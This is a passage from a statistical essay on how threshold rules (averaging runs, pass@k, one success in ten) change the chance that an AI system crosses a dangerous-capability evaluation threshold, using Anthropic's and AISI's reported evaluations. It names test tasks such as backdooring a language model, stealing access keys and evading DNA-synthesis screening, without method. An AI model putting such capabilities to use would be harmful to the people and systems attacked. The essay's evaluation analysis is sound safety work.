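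If μ equals k, the median score is also k, and the system reaches k in more than half of all runs. If μ is higher than k, some of the rates can be lowered until μ equals k. The threshold probability is then above one half, and lowering rates cannot increase it, so it must have been above one half before. Similarly, raising rates until μ equals k − 1 shows that the threshold probability is below one half for any expected score of k − 1 or less.

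Jogdeo and Samuels (1968), in *Monotone Convergence of Binomial Probabilities and a Generalization of Ramanujan's Equation*, studied the median for unequal rates. For equal rates and an expected score of exactly k, they also give a formula that determines how far above one half the threshold probability lies. It is

P(S ≥ k) = ½ + z × P(S = k),

where z is between one third and two thirds. With 100 tasks at a rate of 0.5, the probability of a score of exactly 50 is about 0.08, and z is one half by symmetry, so the probability of reaching a threshold of 50 is about 0.54. By Hoeffding's inequality, this is also the lowest value that any 100 independent tasks with an expected score of 50 can have.

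The rule does not settle the case where μ lies strictly between k − 1 and k. With five tasks, a threshold of three and an expected score of 2.5, the threshold probability can be anything from 0.42 to 0.58. Using the method of the previous subsection, we can narrow the undecided range. For the same number of tasks and threshold, an expected score below about 2.38 always gives a probability under one half, and one above about 2.62 always gives a probability over one half. The running example, with an expected score of 2.2, is therefore less likely than not to reach its threshold, whatever the individual rates are.

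### The most likely score

The expected score also nearly determines the most likely score, or mode. The distribution rises to a single peak, or to two equal neighbouring peaks, and then falls. According to Darroch (1964), in *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials*, the expected score either fixes the mode or narrows it down to the two nearest whole numbers. Tang and Tang give the exact boundaries. If μ lies between the whole numbers j and j + 1, then

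- the mode is j if μ is less than j + 1/(j + 2);
- the mode is j + 1 if μ is more than j + 1 − 1/(n − j + 1);
- otherwise it may be either, or both.

For five tasks and an expected score between 2 and 3, the boundaries are 2.25 and 2.75. The running example is just below 2.25, so its most likely score must be 2. Kleiner describes the suite exactly on the lower boundary, where three tasks have a success rate of 0.75 and the rest are impossible. In that suite, scores of 2 and 3 each have probability 0.42.

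The threshold can be the most likely score even when the system will probably miss it. Raising the three success rates from 0.75 to 0.767 gives an expected score of 2.3 and makes 3 the most likely score. The system still completes all three tasks in only 45% of runs and scores 0, 1 or 2 in the other 55%.

Kleiner extends the comparison to scores that are further apart. A score of 4 can be more likely than a score of 2 only if the expected score μ exceeds about 2.84, however many tasks the suite has. When two scores are at least three apart, the higher score can be more likely than the lower score j only if μ exceeds j + 1.

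### The effect of suite size

With only five tasks, an expected score of 2.2 can correspond to quite different probabilities of reaching the threshold, and even a system whose expected score is well below the threshold sometimes reaches it. Larger suites separate systems much more sharply. In the table below, all tasks have the same success rate and the threshold is half the number of tasks.

| Tasks | Threshold | Rate 0.45 | Rate 0.50 | Rate 0.55 |
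|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 500 | under 0.001 | 0.51 | over 0.999 |

If the threshold is half the tasks, raising the success rate from 0.45 to 0.55 increases the probability of reaching it from 0.50 to 0.74 with ten tasks, and from nearly 0 to nearly 1 with a thousand. The effect is larger with more tasks because the standard deviation of the score is at most √n/2 for n tasks, so it grows more slowly than the number of tasks. It is at most 22% of the maximum score for five tasks, 5% for a hundred and 1.6% for a thousand.

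By Hoeffding's inequality, the equal-rate figures also give guarantees for suites whose tasks have unequal success rates. Suppose an evaluator knows only a system's expected score and wants to be sure that the system reaches the threshold in fewer than 5% of runs. With 100 independent tasks and a threshold of 50, an expected score of 41, or 82% of the threshold, is low enough. With five tasks and a threshold of three, the expected score has to be much lower relative to the threshold, at most about 0.9, or 30%.

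A simpler bound, which Tang and Tang call the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, requires no binomial calculation. For a threshold k above μ,

P(S ≥ k) ≤ (μ/k)^k × ((n − μ)/(n − k))^(n−k).

For 100 tasks with an expected score of 41, the simple bound puts the probability of reaching a threshold of 50 at no more than 0.19. This is rather loose for tasks scored as success or failure, where the probability is highest when all tasks have the same success rate, and even then is only about 0.04. But the bound also applies to tasks with partial credit, as long as they are independent and each is worth between 0 and 1 point. It can also be good enough when the expected score is further below the threshold. With an expected score of 30, for example, it shows that the probability is at most 0.0002.

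### Unequal rates in larger suites

Differences between success rates still matter in a larger suite. Suppose a suite has 40 tasks with an average success rate of 0.4, which gives an expected score of 16, and the threshold is 20. If every task has a rate of 0.4, the probability of reaching the threshold is 0.13. If half the tasks have a rate of 0.7 and the other half 0.1, the probability is 0.075, because the variance falls from 9.6 to 6 and a score at least four above the expected score becomes less likely. If the system always completed 16 of the tasks and never completed the other 24, it would never reach the threshold.

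When the expected score is above the threshold, variation in the rates raises the probability of reaching it instead. With an average rate of 0.6 and the same threshold of 20, the probability is 0.93 if all tasks have the same rate and 0.97 if half have a rate of 0.9 and half 0.3. In these examples, an evaluator who replaces varied rates with their average therefore overestimates the weaker system's chances and underestimates the stronger one's.

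The same pattern holds when both suites have unequal rates. One set of rates is more unequal than another if it can be produced from the other by repeatedly moving two rates further apart without changing their sum. Tang and Tang report that the more unequal set never has the higher threshold probability when k is at least μ + 3, and never the lower when k is at most μ − 1. Between these bounds, either set can have the higher probability. The 40-task example, with a threshold of 20 and an expected score of 16, meets the first condition. In the five-task example, only a threshold of 1 meets either condition.

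An evaluator may want a single success rate that never overestimates the probability of reaching a threshold, or one that never underestimates it. The average guarantees neither across all thresholds. By another theorem in Tang and Tang's survey, a suite of equal tasks is never more likely than the actual suite to reach any threshold if and only if its common success rate is no higher than the geometric mean of the actual success rates (the nth root of their product). In the running example, this geometric mean is about 0.337. The matching upper limit is 1 minus the geometric mean of the failure rates. That mean is 0.444 here, so equal tasks with a success rate of 0.556 are never less likely than the actual suite to reach a threshold.

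At a threshold of three, these two rates give probabilities of 0.21 and 0.60. That range is wider than the 0.187 to 0.394 that follows from the expected score alone, because each rate has to give a valid bound at every threshold. The lower rate has to reproduce the actual probability of completing all five tasks, and the upper rate has to reproduce the probability of failing them all.

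## How the threshold rule changes the probability

Even when the success rates are known exactly, the probability of meeting a rule such as "at least 50% of the five tasks" depends on how many attempts the evaluator makes and how the evaluator combines them. In the running example, the probability is 0.36 for a single run, 0.19 for the average score over ten runs, and 0.9998 if the evaluator tries each task ten times and counts it as passed when any attempt succeeds.

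### Averaging several runs

Half of five tasks is 2.5, so a single run needs a score of at least 3 to meet the rule. Over ten runs, an average of at least 2.5 requires at least 25 successes in 50 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the number of successes again has a Poisson-binomial distribution, in which each of the five success rates appears ten times. Its mean is 22 and its variance is 8.2, and the probability of 25 or more successes is about 0.19.

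Averaging R runs leaves the expected score unchanged but divides the variance by R. The table compares the running example with a second system, whose success rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 give an expected score of 2.8.

| Runs averaged | Standard deviation of the average | Threshold probability, μ = 2.2 | Threshold probability, μ = 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.89 |
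| 100 | 0.09 | 0.0006 | 0.9996 |

As the evaluator makes more runs, the result depends less on chance and more on whether the system's expected score, μ, exceeds 2.5. The probability of reaching the threshold stays near one half only if μ is exactly 2.5.

Averaging over runs also makes small differences in the threshold's wording matter. In a single run of five tasks, "at least 50%", "more than 50%" and "at least three tasks" all mean a score of 3 or more. When the score is averaged over ten runs, the running example meets "at least 50%" with probability 0.19, "more than 50%" with probability 0.11, and "at least three tasks" with probability 0.005.

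Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes an averaged rule used for Claude Opus 4. The company selected 42 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and set the threshold at a pass rate above 50%, averaged over ten runs. Claude Opus 4 solved 16.6 problems on average and needed more than 21. If 16.6 was its true expected score and the attempts were independent, then by Hoeffding's inequality a single run would have exceeded the threshold at most about 6% of the time, and a ten-run average less than once in 100,000 times.

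This threshold was meant to represent the ability to "reliably complete a majority of tasks" that take a junior engineer two to eight hours. An average doesn't measure reliability. A model that solved each problem in 51% of attempts would have an expected pass rate above the threshold without being reliable on any of them. To measure reliability, an evaluator could count a task only if at least half of its ten attempts succeed. The model in the running example would then complete three tasks with probability 0.33. With more attempts per task, that probability would fall towards zero, because only two of the five success rates are above one half.

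### Counting a task after one success in ten

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, set a much lower bar for each task. Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, and the model met the threshold if it passed at least 50% of the tasks. Anthropic applied this rule to Claude 3 Opus in 2024.

To calculate the threshold probability, we first convert each success rate. If the attempts are independent, all ten fail with probability (1 − p)^10, so the task counts with probability

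1 − (1 − p)^10.

| Success rate per attempt | Probability that the task counts |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | over 0.9999 |
| 0.6 | 0.9999 |
| 0.4 | 0.994 |
| 0.2 | 0.893 |
| 0.1 | 0.651 |

The same recursion applies, with the converted probabilities in place of the success rates. In the running example, the expected number of tasks that count is 4.54, and the probability that at least three count is 0.9998. The system misses the threshold about once in 4,300 evaluations, whereas a single run misses it nearly two times in three.

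A weaker system that succeeds in only 10% of attempts at every task completes three or more tasks in a single run with probability 0.0086. Under the one-in-ten rule, each task counts with probability 0.651, and the probability of reaching the threshold rises to 0.77.

The rule therefore sets the threshold at a much lower level of ability than "50%" suggests. If all five tasks have the same success rate, a single run has a 50% chance of reaching three tasks when that rate is 0.5. Under the one-in-ten rule, a rate of 0.067 gives the same chance, because each task then has a 50% chance of at least one success in ten attempts.

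An evaluator could also make ten runs and check whether any run reached a score of 3. This rule is harder to satisfy than the one-in-ten rule because the three successes have to occur in the same run. The table compares the rules for the two systems, with ten attempts per task in every row except the first.

| Rule | Running example | All success rates 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of at least 3 in a single run | 0.36 | 0.0086 |
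| Average score of at least 2.5 | 0.19 | under 0.0001 |
| At least three tasks completed in half or more of attempts | 0.33 | under 0.0001 |
| Score of at least 3 in any of the ten runs | 0.988 | 0.08 |
| At least three tasks completed at least once | 0.9998 | 0.77 |

Extra attempts move the probabilities under the second and last rules in opposite directions. With unlimited attempts, the average depends only on the expected score, while the last rule is met whenever the system has a nonzero chance of success on at least three tasks. Readers therefore can't fully interpret "one success" unless a report gives the number of attempts per task.

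### Why Anthropic set the per-task bar so low

Anthropic explained that a model that passes a task 10% of the time can probably be improved easily, through better prompting or further training, until it succeeds much more often. The company also wanted its tests to trigger before a model became dangerous, because capabilities could grow between evaluations. It described the 50% requirement as a conservative way to provide this safety buffer.

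ARC Evals, which later became METR, advised on the tests. Beth Barnes, whose team there helped draft the testing method, broadly agreed that the threshold would very probably trigger before an irreversible catastrophe. Her agreement depended partly on details such as the 10% bar, about $1,000 of computing per task, and training the model on similar tasks beforehand. A low bar can make up for some weakness in the testing, but if poor tools reduce the success rate per attempt from 0.1 to 0.01, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts falls from 0.65 to 0.10.

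Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) reports that Claude 3 Opus failed at least three of the five tasks, so it could not have reached the threshold even if it had passed the other two. The tasks were to put a hidden back door into a web framework, train a back door into an open language model, break into a database, imitate Anthropic's service to steal users' access keys, and write a program that spreads itself to unprotected machines.

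In practice, the company did not always run ten full attempts per task. It sometimes used a simplified task first, because a model that fails an easier version will presumably fail the full one. It also sometimes stopped before ten attempts when the model repeatedly made no meaningful progress. If only the number of attempts matters, stopping early lowers the probability of reaching the threshold. For the system with success rates of 0.1, making five attempts per task instead of ten would reduce it from 0.77 to 0.33. But the evaluators could also see in the transcripts whether the model had come close to success or made no progress, which the number of failures alone does not show.

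A second rule in the same document applied to cyberattacks. The model had to succeed at least once in five tries in at least two of six classes of expert challenge, and security researchers had to judge that its successful transcripts showed expert-level intuition. If each class consisted of one challenge with a success rate of 0.1, the model would meet the numerical part of the rule with probability 0.78, compared with 0.11 if it had only one attempt at each challenge. The expert judgment made the rule stricter. Claude 3 Opus scored 30% on one vulnerability-discovery task, but the experts were not concerned because it had needed substantial hints.

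### The dispute over what the rule meant

In October 2024, a critic accused Anthropic of misrepresenting its threshold. The critic read the 2023 policy as defining any model that reached 50% as an ASL-3 model, which required the stricter safeguards of AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic's evaluation report on Claude 3 Opus had called the same result a "yellow line", which suggested only a warning. An Anthropic employee replied that the difference was in terminology. A yellow line was a test score beyond which the company could no longer rule out the dangerous capability, and reaching it was supposed to trigger the safeguards.

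The critic withdrew the accusation after another reader pointed to the policy's appendix, where Anthropic had described the five tasks "as examples and as placeholders" that would almost certainly change. The threshold could therefore refer to a broad class of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, with the five as only a sample. Anthropic had already written in *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2024) that the original policy needed clarification in places. It also accepted that fixing results in advance could produce "somewhat crude or arbitrary thresholds", though it valued the protection against commercial pressure to relax them.

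The policy's wording was also ambiguous about how to count repeated attempts. The main text referred to a "50% aggregate success rate", which most naturally means an average over attempts, while the appendix counted tasks passed at least once. In the running example, with ten attempts per task, the probability of reaching the threshold is 0.19 under the first reading and 0.9998 under the second.

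The Claude 3 report then described the bar for each task as "at least a 10% pass rate (i.e., succeeding at one in ten attempts)". These descriptions differ because a system can succeed once in ten attempts even if its success rate is below 10%. A system with a success rate of 0.05 on all five tasks would reach the threshold with probability 0.32 under the one-in-ten rule. If the rule referred to the underlying success rates, that system would never reach the threshold. The running example would always reach it, because its lowest rate is exactly 0.1.

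### Thresholds in the Claude Opus 4 system card

By May 2025, Anthropic was using several kinds of threshold rule at the same time. The table shows some of the rules from its system card, with the results for Claude Opus 4.

| Evaluation | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 42 hard software problems | More than 50% solved, averaged over ten runs | 16.6 solved |
| Removing near-duplicate lines from a file | At least 20% of trials reach a set accuracy | 15 of 46 trials |
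| First long virology task | Best score of five attempts: below 50% rules the risk out, above 80% rules it in | 0.83 |
| Second long virology task | Same limits, for success in at least one of five attempts | 0.72 |
| Evading DNA-synthesis screening | Complete success for at least one of ten pathogens | None |
| Biology laboratory questions | Human level on all four question sets | Three of four |

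The 20% rule for duplicate lines applies to a single task, but it is far stricter than one success in ten. With 46 trials, it requires ten successes. A system with a success rate of 0.1 would have a 0.014 probability of getting that many and a 0.99 probability of getting at least one.

The rules in the last two rows combine tasks in opposite ways. A system with a 0.9 probability of success on each of four independent question sets meets the requirement on all four with probability 0.66. A system with a 0.1 probability of success on each of ten independent pathogens succeeds on at least one with probability 0.65. The two systems are about equally likely to reach their thresholds, although the first is far more likely to succeed on any single task.

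The probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is called pass@k, and it is easy to mistake for an ordinary success rate. A pass@5 of 0.72 can correspond to different single-attempt rates. The rate is 0.22 if every item has the same success rate and the attempts are independent, but 0.72 if the system always solves some items and never solves the others. Limits of 50% and 80% on pass@5 can likewise correspond to single-attempt rates as low as 0.13 and 0.28, which are the values for equal success rates and independent attempts.

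Anthropic counted a cyber challenge as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of 30 attempts. Under this rule, a challenge with a success rate of 0.023 per attempt has an even chance of counting as solved. Anthropic had no formal threshold for cyber capabilities, so these results informed a broader judgment.

The case for such a generous count depends partly on whether an attacker could recognise a success. Claude Opus 4 had a mean score of 0.45 on a set of creative biology questions, but taking its best answer from 30 attempts at each question raised the score to 0.81. Anthropic preferred the mean because an attacker would have no way to tell which answers were correct. With a web exploit, however, an attacker can often test attempts against a copy of the application and discard those that fail. Repeated attempts then help the attacker, so pass@30 is closer to measuring the threat.

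This justification differs from the one Anthropic gave in 2023. If a 10% success rate shows that a little more training would make the model dependable, then that rate is worrying even when nobody can recognise the correct answer today. An evaluator who adopts the rule for this reason needs evidence that such improvements are easy for the tasks in the suite.

The system card also says that Anthropic tested several snapshots of each model from different stages of training and gave decision-makers every score that any snapshot achieved. If they act on the highest score, that is itself a threshold rule, and each additional snapshot gives the model another chance to reach a threshold. In the running example, the best of three independent runs reaches a score of 3 with probability 0.74. This is only a rough guide, because real snapshots differ in ability.

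### When repeated attempts add nothing

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^10 requires independent attempts at each task. Suppose a task needs a program that the evaluator installs once, before all ten attempts. The installation works one time in ten, and the system always completes the task if the installation works. Each attempt then succeeds with probability 0.1, but all ten share the same result, so the probability of at least one success is also 0.1, not the 0.65 given by the formula. If all five tasks behave this way, independently of each other, the probability of completing at least three stays at 0.0086 under the one-in-ten rule.

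If a language model always chooses its most likely next word and nothing else in the test varies, it repeats the same attempt each time. Its success rate on each task is therefore 0 or 1, and ten attempts at a task provide no more information than one.

Partial dependence gives results in between. If a shared condition makes the success rate 0.2 half the time and 0 otherwise, the average rate is still 0.1. At least one of ten attempts succeeds with probability

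½ × (1 − 0.8^10) + ½ × 0 = 0.446.

With five such tasks, independent of each other, the threshold probability is 0.40. It falls from 0.77 because (1 − p)^10 is convex, which means its average over varying values of p is larger than its value at the average p. Variation in a shared success rate therefore always makes ten failures more likely, so the independent formula gives an upper limit.

The formula can also underestimate the probability. Under the 2023 policy, people were to read the transcripts of failed attempts and adjust the model's tools if, for example, it kept giving up early. Later attempts would then be more likely to succeed than the first, so the chance of a success in ten attempts would be higher than if the conditions had stayed the same.

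### How the spread of success rates limits the gains

Convexity has a similar effect across tasks. Five tasks with a success rate of 0.1 each have the same expected score as one task with a rate of 0.5 and four impossible ones. After ten independent attempts at each task, the expected number of tasks completed at least once is 3.26 for the first suite and about one for the second. An average success rate therefore doesn't determine how much repetition will help.

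If a model has probability p of solving a task on each attempt, the probability that it fails all R attempts is (1 − p)^R, which falls exponentially as R grows. Results averaged over a whole suite often improve much more slowly, following a power law in the number of attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) attributes this difference to a small share of tasks with extremely low success rates, which are almost the only tasks still unsolved after many attempts.

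A simple case shows how this works. Suppose that the success rates in a very large suite are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average probability that a task remains unsolved after R attempts is

∫ (1 − p)^R dp = 1/(R + 1),

with the integral taken from 0 to 1. This is 0.09 after ten attempts and 0.01 after a hundred. If every task had a success rate of 0.5 instead, the suite would have the same average, but only one task in a thousand would remain unsolved after ten attempts. More generally, if the density of success rates near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), the unsolved share falls roughly in proportion to R^(−b). The smaller b is, the more nearly impossible tasks the suite contains and the slower the gains.

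With a threshold of three tasks, the hardest tasks may not matter. In the running example, ten attempts give the system a dependable chance of completing the three easiest tasks, so it can reach the threshold without ever completing the tasks with success rates of 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of five, the system must complete every task at least once. The probability of doing so in ten attempts is only 0.58, and most of the shortfall comes from the task with a success rate of 0.1.

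### Fixed and freshly drawn suites

So far, every evaluation has used the same five tasks. An evaluator might instead draw five tasks at random from a large pool, either to prevent developers from training on them or because the question is about a whole class of tasks. The result then also depends on which tasks are drawn.

Suppose the pool contains equal numbers of tasks with each of the five success rates in the running example. With independent draws, the score of a single run has the binomial distribution from the earlier comparison. Its variance is therefore 1.232 instead of 0.82, and the threshold probability is 0.389 instead of 0.359.

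For a single attempt, the variance divides into two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p,

or 0.2464 = 0.164 + 0.0824. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first part prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. The second is data noise, which comes from the selection of questions. Together they make up the total noise.

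Repeated runs reduce the two kinds of noise differently. If the evaluator draws one suite of five tasks and runs it R times, the variance of the average score is

5 × (0.0824 + 0.164/R).

More runs shrink only the second term. The table compares the result with those for a fixed suite and for a procedure that draws new tasks for every run.

| Runs averaged | Fixed suite | One random suite, repeated | New random suite each run |
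|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 1.232 | 1.232 |
| 10 | 0.082 | 0.494 | 0.123 |
| 100 | 0.008 | 0.420 | 0.012 |

With one random suite, the variance never falls below 0.412. About 34% of suites drawn from this pool have an expected score of at least 2.5, although the average over all suites is 2.2. As the evaluator adds runs, the probability that the average reaches 2.5 therefore settles at a little under one third, whereas it falls to zero on the original five tasks. Only a larger sample of tasks can remove this uncertainty.

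Wang found that when two models answer the same questions, the prediction noise in the difference between their scores is typically larger than the data noise, so averaging several answers to each question can make the comparison considerably more precise. In our example, prediction noise is also about twice as large as data noise for a single attempt. After ten runs of one suite, data noise is five times as large as prediction noise, so adding new tasks would help more than further runs.

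Random selection also affects the one-in-ten rule. All ten attempts at a drawn task share its success rate, so the correct method is to calculate the probability of at least one success for each of the five possible rates and then average the results. This gives a random task a 0.908 probability of counting, whereas using the average rate of 0.44 would wrongly give 0.997. A freshly drawn suite reaches the threshold with probability 0.993, compared with 0.9998 for the fixed suite. The random suite falls short about thirty times as often because it sometimes contains several of the hardest tasks.

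This difference matters to the dispute over Anthropic's rule. If the five tasks were themselves the threshold, the result on them showed whether the model had reached it, apart from chance in the attempts. If they stood for a broader class, they were a very small sample of it. Suppose a model could pass 60% of all tasks in the class, counting one success in ten attempts as a pass. In 32% of random draws of five tasks, it could pass fewer than three, and the evaluation would place it below a threshold it had crossed.

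## Estimating success rates from few attempts

The calculations so far used the true success rates, but evaluators only know how often the system succeeded in the attempts they made. The simplest way to estimate the threshold probability is to treat each observed frequency as the true success rate and run the usual recursion. The result, called a plug-in estimate, can be far from the true probability when there are few attempts per task.

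### Observed frequencies in place of true rates

With one attempt per task, every observed frequency is 0 or 1, and the recursion assigns all the probability to the score the system got. The plug-in threshold probability is therefore 0 or 1. In the running example, it is 1 for the 36% of evaluators whose run reaches the threshold and 0 for the rest.

The plug-in estimate is at least correct on average, for any number of attempts, if the observed success frequencies are independent and each is correct on average. This is because the threshold probability is linear in each success rate when the others are held fixed.

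The estimated variance of the score is too small, however. Let p̂ be the observed frequency in m attempts at a task with success rate p. The variance of p̂ is p(1 − p)/m, so the average of p̂² exceeds p² by that amount, and

average of p̂(1 − p̂) = p(1 − p)(1 − 1/m).

The same factor applies to every task, so it also applies to the whole variance. The table shows the effect in the running example and how much the plug-in threshold probability varies between evaluators.

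| Attempts per task | Average estimated variance (true value 0.82) | Standard deviation of the plug-in threshold probability (true value 0.36) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.04 |

Multiplying the estimated variance by m/(m − 1) removes its bias when there are at least two attempts per task. The spread in the last column is harder to reduce. With ten attempts per task, one evaluator could easily report a threshold probability of 0.25 and another 0.5 for the same system. Even the best split of 50 attempts between the tasks, with about 14 for the middle task and 5 for the easiest, would only reduce the standard deviation from 0.13 to 0.12.

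Plug-in estimates for rules that count repeated attempts are usually biased, because the formula raises the success rate to a power. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) considers the probability that k attempts at a task all succeed. The plug-in estimate p̂^k, where p̂ is the observed success rate, is too high on average. For example, with ten observed attempts at a task with a true success rate of 0.5, the estimated probability of two successes in a row averages 0.275 instead of 0.25. An unbiased alternative is the share of all sets of k observed attempts that contain only successes.

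### How uncertain a single success rate is

In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model was the first to complete the whole attack, and it did so in 3 of its 10 attempts.

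The observed frequency is 0.3, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.65. The interval contains every success rate that gives at least a 2.5% chance of three or more successes and at least a 2.5% chance of three or fewer. The result is therefore compatible with a model that completes the attack anywhere from about once in fifteen attempts to nearly two times in three.

In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the model had completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. If both versions had the same success rate, chance would split the nine successes at least this unevenly 37% of the time, so these 20 attempts are weak evidence of improvement. The newer version also completed a second simulated attack, previously unsolved, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is further evidence of improvement.

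Many evaluation reports calculate error bars with a simpler formula, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/m). It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that this formula is unsuitable for small evaluations. The table compares it with three alternatives for ten attempts at one task.

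| Method | 95% interval, 3 successes in 10 | 95% interval, 0 successes in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal formula | 0.02 to 0.58 | 0 to 0 |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0.07 to 0.65 | 0 to 0.31 |
| Wilson | 0.11 to 0.60 | 0 to 0.28 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.11 to 0.61 | 0.002 to 0.28 |

The normal formula gives an interval of zero width whenever all attempts fail or all succeed. Near those extremes, it can also give limits below 0 or above 1. Bowyer and colleagues found both problems in published results from a benchmark of 20 questions.

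They also simulated 80,000 evaluations with 3 to 100 questions each, for systems whose true success rates they had chosen. With 100 questions, the normal formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed results, also contained it less than 95% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% even for small evaluations.

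This comparison favoured the Bayesian intervals, because the researchers drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method assumes. When they repeated it with other distributions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the normal formula. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals over the exact one, which is usually wider than necessary. An evaluator who needs a guarantee may still prefer the exact interval, since its coverage never falls below 95%.

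Setting every task's success rate to the same end of its interval exaggerates the uncertainty in a threshold probability. Suppose the system in the running example succeeds in 9, 6, 4, 2 and 1 of ten attempts at the five tasks. The threshold probability is 0.02 with all five rates at the lower ends of their exact intervals and 0.90 with all five at the upper ends. But the five observed frequencies are very unlikely to all be that far off in the same direction. The standard deviation of 0.13 suggests a range of roughly 0.1 to 0.6.

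### Tasks with no observed success

If a system fails all ten attempts at a task, the plug-in estimate of its success rate is 0, and so is the estimated standard error. The system may still be able to do the task, since with a true success rate of 0.05 it would fail all ten attempts 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). At 95% confidence, ten failures in ten attempts rule out only success rates above 0.26, and five failures in five attempts rule out only rates above 0.45. The limit of 0.26 is lower than the 0.31 in the table because it puts the whole 5% error on one side.

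Even hundreds of failed attempts can give a misleading estimate. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026) describes simulated tasks whose exact success probabilities the researchers could calculate. In one setting, the probability was 1/70 (1.43%), but all 256 attempts failed, which had about a 2.5% chance of happening. The bootstrap gave an error band of zero width, because resampling a list of failures never produces a success. The Wilson interval extended to 1.48%, just far enough to include the true value.

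Bayesian estimates avoid zeros by starting from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the evaluator believes about the success rate before testing. The counts turn it into a posterior distribution. With a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, s successes in m attempts give a posterior mean of

(s + 1)/(m + 2).

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the success rate as (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s successes in n attempts. For zero successes in ten attempts, the estimate is 1/12, or about 0.083. This is small for one task, but twenty such tasks add 1.67 to the expected score, even though the system failed all 200 attempts. If the threshold is a score of three, these tasks contribute more than half of it.

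### Predicting one new run from posterior means

An evaluator may have a posterior distribution for each task's success rate. If the uncertainty about each rate is independent of the uncertainty about the others, the predicted probability that a single new run reaches the threshold depends only on the means of these distributions, not on their widths.

To see why, start with known success rates. The probability of a particular pattern of successes and failures is then a product with one factor per task, either p_i or 1 − p_i. Uncertainty about the rates means averaging this product over their posterior distributions. Because the uncertainties are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages. Each factor is also linear in its own rate, so its average depends only on the posterior mean, r_i. In terms of the generating function,

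E[∏ (1 − p_i + p_i z)] = ∏ (1 − r_i + r_i z).

The right-hand side is the generating function of a Poisson-binomial distribution with success rates r_i, so the evaluator can run the recursion once, on the posterior means. For counts of 9, 6, 4, 2 and 1 in ten attempts and a uniform prior, these means are 0.833, 0.583, 0.417, 0.250 and 0.167. The expected score is 2.25, and the threshold probability is 0.39. The plug-in estimate is lower, at 0.36, because it leaves out the prior, which pulls every rate towards one half, and not because it ignores uncertainty in the rates. A thousand attempts per task would give the same prediction if the posterior means were unchanged.

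Each task's variance, r(1 − r), already includes the uncertainty about its success rate p. It is the average of p(1 − p) plus the variance of p, as it was for randomly drawn tasks, except that p now varies over the posterior distribution. Summed over the five tasks, the variance is 0.95, of which 0.88 comes from the chance of success or failure on each attempt and 0.07 from not knowing the rates.

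The variance of the average score over R future runs is 0.88/R + 0.07, so more runs reduce the first term but not the second. The posterior standard deviation of the long-run average is therefore about 0.27. If a rule requires an average score of at least 2.5 over a very large number of runs, the system meets it with probability about 0.18. An evaluator who treated the posterior means as the true rates would put this probability at almost zero, because the expected score of 2.25 is below the threshold.

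The shortcut also fails if a task counts as solved when at least one of ten attempts succeeds. Suppose a task has no successes in its first ten attempts, and the prior is uniform. Treating the posterior mean as the true success rate gives a 0.58 probability of at least one success in the next ten attempts. Averaging over the posterior distribution gives 0.48, because the same unknown rate applies to all ten attempts. Uncertainty shared by all tasks, such as doubt about whether the testers used good prompts, invalidates the result even for a single run.

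### Learning the spread of success rates from all tasks

Suppose an evaluator adds twenty harder tasks to the running example. The system succeeds in 9, 6, 4, 2 and 1 of ten attempts at the five original tasks, and fails all ten attempts at each new task. If success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the system would fail all ten attempts at only one task in eleven, on average. Here it does so at twenty of the twenty-five tasks, so the uniform prior fits these results poorly.

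A hierarchical model uses this information by estimating the distribution of success rates from all the tasks together. A common choice is a beta distribution, whose two parameters, a and b, allow for many shapes, including one with most rates near zero and a few much higher. The posterior mean for a task with s successes in m attempts is then

(s + a)/(m + a + b).

The estimate for each task is a weighted average of its observed success rate and the mean of the fitted distribution, a/(a + b). After m attempts, the observed rate has weight m/(m + a + b), so the more attempts a task has, the less its estimate depends on the other tasks.

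Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, choose a and b by maximum likelihood, taking the values that make the observed counts most probable. For the 25 tasks here, this gives a ≈ 0.07 and b ≈ 0.77. The table compares the resulting threshold probability with those from two fixed priors, the uniform and the Jeffreys. The Jeffreys prior is a standard alternative that gives more weight than the uniform prior to rates near 0 and 1.

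| Method | Estimated rate after 0 successes in 10 | Contribution of the twenty tasks to the expected score | Probability of completing at least three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
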